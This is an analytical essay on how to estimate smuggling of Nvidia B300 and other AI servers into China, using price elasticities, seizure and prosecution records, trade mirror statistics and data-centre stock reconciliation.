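The price rise from 4 to 7 million yuan is documented well enough to use in the constant-elasticity demand curve. The table shows imports of B300 servers in April 2026 as a share of their late 2025 level, first if demand was unchanged and then if buyers wanted twice as many servers at any given price. The last column shows how much demand would have had to grow to keep imports constant.

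| Elasticity | Imports if demand is unchanged | Imports if demand doubles | Growth in demand that keeps imports level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 151% | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 57% | 114% | 1.75 times |
| 2 | 33% | 65% | 3.1 times |

Given the token figures, demand could plausibly have doubled in four or five months, particularly as the B300 had been on sale only since September. If it did, and elasticity was one or less, more servers were arriving each month in April than before the price rise.

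The evidence that imports had declined was stronger by December. Asking prices had risen about fivefold, so with an elasticity of 1, demand would also have needed to grow fivefold in a year to keep imports level. With an elasticity of 2, it would have needed to grow 26-fold, which is hard to believe. With an elasticity of 0.5, however, 2.3 times would have been enough, and demand from large developers with urgent needs may well be that insensitive to price. Contract prices provide weaker evidence of a decline than asking prices do. At the September contract price of 10.3 million yuan, demand would have needed to grow only 2.6 times with an elasticity of 1.

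These calculations also assume that anyone willing to pay the price could get a server. If the B300 was out of stock, fewer servers arrived than the demand curve implies, and the market-clearing price was higher than any dealer's quote.

### The market after the November 2026 rule

The 16 November 2026 rule against renting advanced chips abroad to Chinese companies took effect three days later. It cut many Chinese customers off from servers outside China without changing the number of chips in the world, so it was close to a natural experiment on the barrier between the Chinese and foreign markets.

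Three people told CNBC that sellers outside China were suddenly offering unusually large numbers of Nvidia processors, including thousands of B300s, Stan reports. Two of them said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies, and one seller gave the rule as the reason for selling. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said that operators in the Asia-Pacific region with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". B300 rents fell by 7% on his index but rose by nearly 10% inside China. A server cost about $2.8 million in China a week before the rule and $3 million or more afterwards.

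If both rent figures are right, the Chinese rent rose by about 18% relative to the index (1.10 / 0.93). The rule did not cause all of that 18%. The Business Times reports that the index was already falling in October, and Downing, writing a week before the announcement, reports that Nvidia had begun requiring its cloud partners to get at least 51% of their business outside China. It is also unclear which region the index covers. 方 presents it as the US rent, while Jain says it tracks more than 200 data centre companies and attributes the fall to surplus capacity in Asia. Jain's company is building an exchange for computing capacity, and one of CNBC's sources runs a marketplace for AI hardware, so both benefit when people believe that a lot of capacity is being traded.

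There was no general glut either. Rents were still 58% higher than a year before, and Nvidia's interim chief executive said on 17 November that demand far exceeded supply. With new orders taking half a year or more, American and European buyers probably took up the surplus quickly. In that case the rule put computing power out of Chinese companies' reach, an effect that counts of smuggled chips would not include.

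The gap in server prices is much larger than the change in rents. If the offers amounted to 4,000 chips, enough for 500 servers, selling those servers in Shenzhen at $3 million each instead of outside China at $790,000 would bring in an extra $1.1 billion. In an open market, traders would move servers into China until the prices matched. At least some owners chose to advertise to legal buyers instead, although owners who planned to smuggle their servers were unlikely to tell an American marketplace about them.

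So large a price gap means that getting one more server into China was hard in late November 2026. Either it cost a great deal, or the people able to do it were already moving as many as they could. The gap doesn't show how many servers were getting in. It could be the same at ten a month or a thousand, provided that Chinese buyers wanted more than that number and smugglers could not quickly expand. It also reflects American enforcement together with other obstacles, including Beijing's customs controls and the difficulty of finding a trustworthy seller.

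The small rise in Chinese rents helps show how much demand the rule moved back to China. If the number of chips for rent in China was fixed, a 10% rise in rent corresponds to a rise in demand of about 5% at a price elasticity of 0.5, 10% at 1 and 21% at 2. These increases are modest given that Chinese firms dominate the market the rule hit. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, argues that Chinese companies are the main customers for rented computing power in Southeast Asia, and Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia told its partners there to expect a temporary halt in shipments. Most of the effect may not have arrived yet, because data centres have 90 days to obtain licences and tenants with existing leases may still be using their servers.

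Two weeks is also too short to see whether the surplus servers end up in China. Li's August quote allowed 8 to 12 weeks for a B300 to reach Shenzhen, so servers diverted when the rule took effect would arrive between mid-January and mid-February 2027. If the Chinese price then falls towards the price outside, and demand in China has not weakened, smugglers probably brought in the surplus. If the gap persists into the spring, the barrier is probably holding for the B300.

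## What seizures and prosecutions measure

Prices can show that servers have become harder to get in China, but not how many arrive. Seizure counts are based on goods that customs officers have in hand, but they include only the servers officers stopped. Nobody can use these counts to estimate how many servers got through without knowing what share officers catch.

### From seized to landed

Let F be the number of servers that smugglers ship in a year and p the probability that authorities seize any one of them. On average, the number seized is

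S = p × F

and the landed quantity is F − S. If smugglers ship 100 servers and authorities seize 10%, smugglers lose 10 and 90 arrive. The table compares this with three possible changes.

| | Shipped (F) | Seizure probability (p) | Seized (S) | Landed (F − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| Authorities become twice as effective | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Smugglers ship twice as much | 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 |
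| Authorities become twice as effective and smugglers replace what they lose | 113 | 20% | 23 | 90 |

Seizures can double because the authorities catch a larger share of servers or because smugglers ship more. If the authorities go from seizing 10% of smuggled servers to 20%, and smugglers ship the same number, the number reaching China falls by 11%. If smugglers ship twice as many and the authorities still seize 10%, the number reaching China doubles. If the seizure rate rises to 20% and smugglers send enough extra servers to make up for their losses, seizures more than double and China gets as many servers as before. A doubling of seizures therefore doesn't show whether fewer servers are reaching China.

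The number seized is a minimum for the number shipped, but not a very informative one. When authorities seize 20 servers, another 180 have got through if the seizure probability is 10%, 380 if it is 5% and 980 if it is 2%. A small error in that probability changes the estimate more when the probability is low.

Chance also affects seizure totals, because smugglers tend to send servers in batches. Suppose they send 20 consignments a year and each has a 10% chance of seizure. Authorities will catch two a year on average, but none in about 12% of years and four or more in about 13%. Seizures could therefore double or fall to zero from one year to the next without any change in smuggling or enforcement.

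### Cocaine and the missing denominator

Drug researchers have dealt with these problems for decades. In the 1980s, US politicians wanted the armed forces to help catch cocaine smugglers, and the Defense Department asked RAND what this would achieve. Reuter, Crawford and Cave's *Sealing the Borders* (1988) concluded that more interdiction would do little to reduce cocaine consumption. The study simulated smugglers who learned which routes had become risky and moved to others. It also noted, as Caulkins and Reuter later did, that smugglers can replace seized cocaine cheaply.

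Seized servers cost far more to replace than seized cocaine, relative to the sale price. If authorities seized half of all exports, replacing the losses would cost cocaine traffickers about 1% of the retail price, and smugglers of B300 servers about 18% of a $3 million price in Shenzhen. A chip smuggler also has to place a new order that a supplier will accept, which may be harder than arranging another load of cocaine. A seizure therefore probably does more damage to a chip smuggler, but nobody can tell from the number of servers seized how many got through.

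Agencies can put seizure totals in context by publishing a rate. The US Coast Guard reports a removal rate for cocaine, which is the amount it seizes or forces smugglers to dump, divided by the estimated flow on non-commercial vessels in the waters it patrols. Between the 2013 and 2017 fiscal years, the amount removed rose from about 88 to 224 tonnes, while the removal rate fell from 15.3% to 8.2%. The Coast Guard could have cited the tonnage as evidence of great progress or the rate as evidence of failure.

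The accuracy of the removal rate depends on its denominator, which is an estimate of the cocaine flow. The two 2017 figures imply a flow of about 2,730 tonnes, but the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that the whole world manufactured 1,976 tonnes that year. Cocaine at sea is slightly diluted, but not enough to explain the difference, so at least one of the estimates must be badly wrong. The Coast Guard's flow estimate draws on reports of known and suspected smuggling trips, so better intelligence can raise the estimate and lower the removal rate even if smugglers are shipping no more than before.

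UNODC has calculated interception rates by comparing seizures with estimated manufacture. Countries reported seizing 1,275 tonnes of cocaine in 2017, equal to 65% of estimated manufacture by weight. However, the manufacture figure refers to pure cocaine, and many seizures are of diluted powder. If the seized cocaine was 65% pure on average, the interception rate was 42%. The rate would be lower still if two countries had both reported the same seizure from a joint operation. The manufacture estimate depends on surveys of coca fields and on assumptions about how much cocaine a hectare yields.

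These figures also show that seizures can reach a record while the remaining supply grows. Cocaine seizures in 2017 were the highest UNODC had ever reported, up 13% on the year before, but manufacture had grown by 25%. At 65% purity in both years, the cocaine left after seizures grew by about a third.

### Counting for a target

Seizures are even harder to interpret when an agency's reputation or budget depends on them. An agency judged by weight or value has reason to pursue large loads on routes it already knows and to neglect small consignments elsewhere. It also has reason to seize a shipment immediately rather than follow it and perhaps find the network behind it. Prosecutors judged by the number of people they charge may prefer several minor couriers to one well-hidden organiser. In each case, the measured total can rise while more goods get through.

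The agencies that enforce chip controls report their results to the politicians who fund them, though they may not have numerical targets. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Congress approved an extra $44 million for BIS. It also reports that the Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027, which would double the export control workforce. More officers will probably make more seizures, even if smuggling stays the same.

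Totals can also combine very different kinds of cases. According to Gerut, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the year to May 2026 for the smuggling of semiconductor technology to China. If that total includes both a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials for shipping chipmaking equipment and $95 million from Cadence for transferring chip design technology, the two cases make up about 83% of it. Neither case involved finished AI chips, so the total is a poor measure of efforts against server smuggling.

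Even a single announcement can be ambiguous. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, about an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, refers to more than $50 million "in Advanced GPUs" in its subheading but over $50 million "in Nvidia technologies and cash" in its text. Seized cash is evidence of a trade, but seizing it does not keep chips out of China.

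Seizures also depend on what the law forbids. Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship advanced American AI chips only in 2025, so a lack of seizures before then is not evidence that few chips passed through. Since November 2026, the United States has required licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. This made some previously legal shipments illegal, and seizures may rise in 2027 for that reason alone.

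### Seizures and criminal cases over AI chips

The public record consists of a few seizures and more criminal cases. The Straits Times (2026), in *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, describes a seizure in June 2026, and *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport* (Reuters, 2026) gives its value in US dollars. *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (AsiaOne, 2026) and *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (Associated Press, 2026) describe another in October.

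The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the charges against Supermicro's co-founder and two others. The department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) covers the case against the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian company, and CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) adds the export dates. Gerut describes a case in Tampa, Florida, and another that involved failed orders. The court dates and the Taiwanese figures come from EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. The value in the Singapore case is the one prosecutors gave a court there in March 2025.

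| Case | When the goods moved | Quantity | Value | Stage | Proof and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur airport | June 2026 | 72 servers | $12.9 million | Stopped in transit | Customs confiscated the servers and is investigating |
| Kuala Lumpur airport | October 2026 | 30 servers | $12.2 million | Stopped in transit | Customs seized the servers and is investigating |
| Singapore server fraud | 2023–2024 | Not given | $390 million | Charged afterwards | Fraud charges, with a fourth executive charged by June 2026 |
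| Earthmade Computer | 2023–2024 | Not given | Over $300 million | Charged afterwards | Owner indicted and arrested, October 2026 |
| Supermicro | 2024–2025 | Not given | About $2.5 billion bought, of which at least $510 million allegedly reached China | Charged afterwards | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Hao Global (Operation Gatekeeper) | October 2024 – May 2025 | Not given | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Partly stopped, partly charged afterwards | Company and owner pleaded guilty, two more men charged |
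| Tampa | October 2024 – January 2025, with later attempts | 400 A100s shipped; 10 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Not given | Partly stopped, partly charged afterwards | Prosecutors' account in court |
| Taiwan | Not given | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 allegedly entered China | Not given | Charged afterwards | Nine people indicted, August 2026 |
| Kelly, English and Zheng | Orders from October 2023 | 750 servers, then 500 | $170 million for the first order | Failed before shipment | Charges, March 2026 |

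Although the Malaysian seizures have the best physical evidence, they provide the least information about the trade. Both times, customs officers found falsely described servers in the airport's free trade zone, in transit between two Asian countries. Officials have not named either country, so the seizures may not have kept any chips out of China. AsiaOne reports that customs linked at least five cases to one syndicate, worth more than 100 million ringgit in total. The June and October seizures alone come to 102.4 million, so either the other three were very small or the total is well above 100 million.

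The size of the drop between the two seizures depends on the unit used. The number of servers fell by 58% between June and October, but their total value fell by only about 6%, because the average value per server rose from about $180,000 to about $407,000. The October average is close to the lower US price quoted for a B300 server, but customs has not identified the chips, and a mixture of newer and older models could have the same average value. The headlines in The Straits Times and AsiaOne give $16.7 million and $15.5 million in Singapore dollars, and an analyst who took these for US dollars would overstate the combined value by more than a quarter.

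Singapore police charged three men in February 2025 with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The Straits Times later reported charges against a fourth executive, the chief financial officer of a local technology firm. Singapore charged them with fraud because it does not enforce American export rules as such. A conviction would show that the men lied to the suppliers. The servers went on to Malaysia, and the charges do not establish that the servers reached China.

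The Hao Global case is further along. Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The company received more than $50 million in transfers from China, and the judge was due to sentence Hsu in February 2026. Prosecutors separately charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who were in custody when the department announced the case in December 2025. Hsu's guilty plea is stronger evidence than an indictment, but the $160 million includes exports he only attempted, so it is an upper limit on what the scheme could have added to China's stock.

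In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. The indictment alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often describe the whole $2.5 billion as diverted. For example, AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) says the defendants conspired to divert that amount. The indictment describes "massive quantities" going to China, but the $2.5 billion is the total the intermediary bought, and some of those servers may have gone elsewhere or stayed where they were.

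The broker Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. According to EconoTimes, Sun must testify if prosecutors ask, and the judge will sentence him in September 2027. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Ruei-Tsang Chang remains at large. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed but does not show how many servers reached China. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

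The number of cases varies by source. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes listed five American prosecutions with 14 defendants, including cases in Tampa, Houston and Los Angeles. The Los Angeles case appears to be the one in which prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 with shipping chips worth tens of millions of dollars. Those three cases, together with the Supermicro case, the Earthmade Computer case and the Kelly, English and Zheng case, make at least six. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica, reports that the nine people indicted in Taiwan include an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees.

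### One shipment or several years

A seizure reveals one shipment, usually within weeks. Malaysian customs found the servers on June 5 and announced the find on June 26. A prosecution can reveal years of past shipments, but only long after they arrived. The exports in the Earthmade case took place in 2023 and 2024, and prosecutors made the arrest in October 2026. According to the indictment, the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, about two and a half years before the charges. A lawyer who spoke to Gerut said most such investigations take years.

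The wave of charges in 2026 is therefore mostly evidence about smuggling from 2023 to 2025. It does not show that smuggling increased in 2026, and a chart of arrests by year would put its peak too late. Sorting cases by the year the goods moved corrects this but undercounts recent smuggling, because prosecutors have had less time to uncover it.

Suppose smugglers run ten schemes every year. Of each year's ten, prosecutors charge one that year, one the next year and two the year after that. An analyst who sorted the cases at the end of 2026 by when the goods moved would find four schemes from 2024, two from 2025 and one from 2026, so a steady trade would appear to have shrunk by three-quarters in two years. Sorting the cases by the date of the charges would show four every year. But if all smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025, this method would still show three cases in 2026.

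Prosecutions can also correct earlier measurements. In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working copies and that the real servers were already in China. An estimate of diversion based on the inspection would have classed all 2,107 as accounted for, but after the indictment the same count became evidence of large-scale diversion. Passing an inspection is therefore weaker evidence that servers have not been diverted than it seems, particularly if the buyer knows when inspectors are coming.

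The largest schemes are not necessarily typical. Investigators are more likely to notice someone who orders billions of dollars' worth of servers than someone who orders a few, and a large case is more likely to justify years of work. But a large buyer can also afford more convincing records. It's hard to tell which effect is stronger, so the known cases are a poor basis for estimating what share of smuggled chips moves through large networks.

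### Seized value against alleged flow

The two seizures by Malaysian customs at the airport were worth about $25 million together. In the Supermicro case, servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China in about three weeks of 2025, an average of roughly $24 million a day. The two seizures were therefore worth about as much as one day of that alleged scheme's shipments at its busiest.

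Known seizures in 2025 and 2026 total about $75 million, including the $50 million in goods and cash from Operation Gatekeeper. In the Supermicro, Earthmade and Hao Global cases, prosecutors allege a combined total of at least $970 million in exports or attempted exports between 2023 and 2025, counting only the $510 million for Supermicro. Counting the full $2.5 billion for Supermicro raises the total to about $2.96 billion. The seizures equal 2.5% to 8% of these amounts.

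This percentage does not measure the seizure probability p. The Malaysian servers moved in 2026, after all the alleged exports, and may have been going to a country other than China. Some of the Gatekeeper money is cash. The alleged exports include only schemes that investigators discovered, and adding the undiscovered ones would lower the percentage. Governments may also have made unannounced seizures, and including those would raise it. The unannounced seizures are probably smaller than the undiscovered trade, since authorities have reason to publicise their successes, but nobody has measured either.

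Comparing shipments within a single scheme avoids the mismatch in years, but the share stopped can depend on whether it is measured in chips or computing power. In the Tampa case, prosecutors said that 400 A100s reached China and that law enforcement disrupted two later attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100 chips and the other 50 H200s. If each supercomputer contained eight H100s, authorities stopped 130 of 530 chips, or 25%. But the 400 A100s equal about 126 H100e and the stopped chips about 130, so authorities blocked about half of the computing power.

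Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China, which would mean 43% did not. Neither the Taiwan case nor the Tampa case is a fair sample of smuggling, because investigators eventually uncovered both schemes. Officers are far more likely to stop a shipment from a smuggler they are already watching than from one they have never heard of. In the Tampa case, the disrupted attempts came after the successful ones, which fits this pattern.

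### Deterrence

So far the number of servers shipped has been independent of the risk of seizure. In practice, some smugglers will give up when the risk rises, and this changes the relationship between seizures and success. Suppose smugglers would ship 1,000 servers a year if there were no risk, and that shipments fall steadily to zero as the seizure probability rises to 40%:

F = 1,000 × (1 − p / 0.4)

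| Seizure probability | Shipped | Seized | Landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 750 | 75 | 675 |
| 20% | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 30% | 250 | 75 | 175 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As enforcement improves, seizures first rise and then fall. A count of 75 seized servers could come from a weak control that lets in 675 or a much stronger one that lets in 175. A count of zero could mean that the authorities are finding nothing or that nobody dares to ship. An agency that wanted to maximise seizures would stop improving once it caught 20% of smuggled servers, when 400 were still getting through.

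The 40% figure is invented, and at recent prices the threshold may be much higher. The break-even formula implies that smugglers who sell at $3 million a server could lose more than three-quarters of their shipments and still break even. Greg Thomas, who runs a company that monitors grey markets in chips, told Gerut that "the money is just too good". Seizures alone are therefore unlikely to deter people who already have customers in China, though prison might if it seemed likely.

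The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that research on ordinary crime suggests the certainty of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Punishment for chip smuggling has been neither certain nor quick. Sun, for example, faces sentencing almost four years after the scheme allegedly began. In messages from March 2024, a defendant in the Kelly, English and Zheng case told a partner to delete references to China, but also wrote that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". If the messages are genuine, fear of the law made the defendants more careful but did not stop them.

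Companies with large lawful businesses have more to lose. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which needed a licence for export to China. Another company's compliance checks stopped the order. A further attempt to buy 500 servers also failed, though Gerut does not give the reason. The rules didn't deter the smugglers, who allegedly tried again, but probably helped make a supplier cautious.

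That one order was worth almost seven times as much as the two Malaysian seizures, yet it would not appear in any record of seized goods. Counting it might also exaggerate what the checks achieved, because the buyers may never have had the money or may have found another supplier later. Records of refused orders would still be a useful complement to seizure records, but suppliers rarely publish them, and the public knows about these two refusals only because prosecutors brought a case.

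Deterrence is also harder to observe than detection, because when someone decides not to smuggle, there are no goods to count and nobody to charge. Some smugglers may have withdrawn after the Supermicro charges in March 2026, but the rise in Chinese prices alone doesn't show this. Better evidence would be a fall in suspicious orders at server sellers, or intermediaries charging more for the same service while demand was steady.

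If Malaysian customs officers find no servers in 2027, the syndicate may have given up, become better at hiding its shipments, or moved to another airport. If it moved, Malaysia's enforcement would have succeeded locally, but the same quantity would still reach China. Customs records from several countries would be more useful than a count from one airport for telling these possibilities apart.

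## Diversion routes and gaps in trade statistics

Customs officers stop few smuggled servers, but they also record the goods that traders declare. Two countries normally record the same shipment, one as an export and the other as an import, and a large difference between their figures can be a sign of false declarations. Economists call this comparison mirror statistics. They developed it mainly to study tax evasion, and it needs some adjustment for chips.

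### Missing imports in China

In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's records of its exports to mainland China with China's records of its imports from Hong Kong. Chinese importers paid tariffs and value-added tax, so they had a reason to declare less than had left Hong Kong. For each product, the two economists calculated

gap = ln(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − ln(imports recorded by China)

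"Tax Rates and Tax Evasion: Evidence from 'Missing Imports' in China" compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, and found that the gap was about 3% larger for each extra percentage point of tax. If one product's tax rate is 20 points above another's, its ratio of recorded exports to recorded imports should be about 1.8 times as high. The gap was also larger when a similar product carried a lower tax, which suggests that some importers were declaring the higher-taxed product as the lower-taxed one.

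Two countries' customs records can differ for many harmless reasons, so a gap on its own is poor evidence of evasion. Fisman and Wei's result is persuasive because the gap grows with the tax rate, and there is no obvious reason why clerical errors would.

Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2008) found in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* that the share of goods reaching China through Hong Kong instead of directly rose with the Chinese tariff, although the detour brought no legal tax advantage. They concluded that Hong Kong's middlemen were probably helping importers evade the tariff. Other factors, such as cheaper transport, would not easily explain the link with the tariff rate.

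People who evade a tariff hide goods from the country of arrival, so recorded exports exceed recorded imports. Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026) reports that in 2025 China recorded $112 billion more in exports to the United States than American customs recorded as arriving, and gives fraud as one possible reason.

Chip smugglers need to hide the destination from the country the servers leave, but buyers in China have had much less reason to deceive Chinese customs. Smuggling should therefore make China's recorded imports larger than the exports to China that other countries record. Buyers may now have more reason to deceive Chinese customs, because Beijing has restricted imports of some Nvidia chips since 2025. If they begin to do so, the gap will shrink even if just as many servers arrive.

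### The Malaysia gap

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is $3.2 billion, or 84% of the Chinese figure, and is in the direction that smuggling would produce.

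Timing can explain little of the gap between Malaysia's and China's records. A server that leaves Malaysia in December and arrives in January is counted in different years, but China's imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a month's delay would account for at most 5% of the gap. Valuation matters a little more. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value and exporting countries do not, and China may also have recorded a grey-market price where Malaysia recorded the legal one. If freight and insurance added 10% and the grey-market price was 1.5 times the legal one, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would appear in China as about $1 billion. Even with a month's delay as well, more than $2.6 billion of the gap would remain.

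Differences in how countries assign trade to a partner could explain far more. China records imports by country of origin, where the goods were made, while an exporting country records where it believes they are going. Malaysia is a major hub for AI server production, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025). The table shows how the same server could appear in the two sets of records.

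| Server's journey | Malaysia's record | China's record | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in Malaysia, sold directly to the mainland | Export to China | Import from Malaysia | None |
| Made in Malaysia, lawfully sold through a dealer in Singapore | Export to Singapore | Import from Malaysia | Wider |
| Made in Malaysia, diverted after a false declaration | Export to another country | Import from Malaysia | Wider |
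| Made in Taiwan, diverted from Malaysia | Export to another country, or none | Import from Taiwan | None |

A lawful sale and a diverted server can widen the gap by the same amount. The last row shows the opposite problem, where diverted servers made elsewhere may not appear in the Malaysia gap at all. Servers that stop in Hong Kong may also be missing, because trade statistics count Hong Kong separately from China, although US export rules treat it as part of China.

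Trade records from Singapore and Hong Kong would help to distinguish these cases. If Malaysian-made servers reached the mainland lawfully through either place, Malaysia should report large server exports there, and Singapore or Hong Kong should report similar re-exports to the mainland. If Malaysia's exports to them are too small to supply $3.2 billion of servers, lawful re-exports cannot explain the full amount.

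Countries generally exclude goods in transit from their trade statistics, so a server that only changed planes in Kuala Lumpur might never count as a Malaysian export. China's import statistics should then list the country where the server was made as its origin, but a trader could wrongly declare Malaysia. Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025 also covers chips in transit, according to TrendForce, so permit records could now fill part of this gap.

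Product codes are the other common source of confusion. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* explains that the international heading for computers, 8471, covers everything from cheap laptops to AI servers. Nvidia classifies its servers under a narrower code, 8471.50, and its separate accelerator cards as computer parts. Mixing these products makes a gap harder to interpret, since some of the missing exports could be ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. It doesn't create a gap, because an ordinary computer adds the same amount to both countries' totals.

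Where customs records give quantities as well as values, the price per machine can help an analyst tell AI servers from ordinary ones. An ordinary server costs perhaps $10,000 and an eight-chip AI server several hundred thousand dollars, so $3.2 billion would buy about 320,000 ordinary servers or, at $400,000 each, 8,000 AI servers.

A gap can also arise when the two countries record the same server under different codes. In the airport seizures, traders declared the servers as "computer components" in June 2026, according to The Straits Times, and as electric components in October, according to the Associated Press. If earlier smugglers did the same and Chinese importers declared servers, Malaysia's component exports to China would be overstated by roughly as much as its server exports were understated. Adding the codes together would then close much of the gap, though the gap would still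 have come from false declarations rather than honest differences in classification.

Smuggling is therefore a plausible explanation for the Malaysia gap, but not the only one. The totals support no claim much stronger than "consistent with", the wording in Juniewicz's title. An approach like Fisman and Wei's could strengthen the evidence. If the gap is much larger for servers than for laptops, and grew when the United States tightened its rules, origin rules become a less likely cause, because they apply to laptops too.

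The gap is also small beside the trade entering Malaysia. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million a year later and $1.87 billion in March 2025. They reached $2.74 billion in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. That month's exports alone equal 86% of the two-year gap. Even if the whole gap were smuggled servers, most of the computers that entered Malaysia either stayed there or left in some other way. Some buyers may also have been stockpiling before the US AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect in May 2025 but which BIS never enforced.

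### Counting machines on site

If a company says its servers are in its data centres, investigators can compare its imports with the machines they find there. This is stock reconciliation, and the calculation is simple:

missing = imported − found − lawfully sold or moved − in storage or transit

The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, of which Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at the sites it visited. Epoch AI thinks the remaining 50,000 (37%) were mostly Blackwell chips and estimates their combined computing power at about 111,000 H100 equivalents.

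The number of missing chips is uncertain because of the last term in the formula. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia later visited more Megaspeed warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

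Warehouse storage is a possible explanation, since a cloud company may receive servers before its data centres are ready, but leaving the chips idle would be expensive. A B300 chip rented for $4.55 an hour in November 2025, so 50,000 idle chips would forgo about $5.5 million a day, or somewhat less if they were older B200s. Nvidia had sold the chips it was counting, so it had an interest in the result. The public evidence fits any number of diverted chips from nearly none to 50,000, and an independent check of serial numbers would narrow that range. A simple count would be weaker evidence, given the alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case.

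Estimates of electricity demand can help check whether chips are plausibly running in a country without inspecting a data centre. The intermediary in the Supermicro case was reportedly a Bangkok company. Epoch AI estimates that the case involved roughly 80,000 chips, or 10,000 eight-chip servers. At about 10 to 14 kilowatts each, the servers would draw 100 to 140 megawatts before cooling. Grunewald also estimates more than 100 megawatts and notes that all of Thailand's data centres have a combined capacity of only a few hundred megawatts. The company is therefore unlikely to have been running all its servers in Thailand, but this comparison can't show where they went.

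A successful reconciliation can also mislead. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, so Chinese customers were probably using much of the computing power of the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found. An audit designed only to detect smuggling would count all of those chips as a success for the controls.

### Following documents and serial numbers

Investigators can also look for individual chips in public records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

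The shipments equal only 0.4% of the Malaysia gap. C4ADS counted chips only where a document named them explicitly, and it thinks its figures almost certainly understate the trade. Both samples are also skewed. Traders who put a restricted model's name on a form are probably less careful than other traders. Universities appear because they publish their purchases, which private companies seldom do. If 56 chips turned up at universities and none at internet companies, this difference in disclosure would be the likely reason.

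Serial numbers can link a machine to a particular sale. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from late November 2026 that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang, who founded Megaspeed. The equipment included a 72-chip system built by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. Gigabyte then matched the serial numbers to a server it had sold to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Gigabyte said it did not know how the machine had reached Shanghai. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says Huang left in August 2025.

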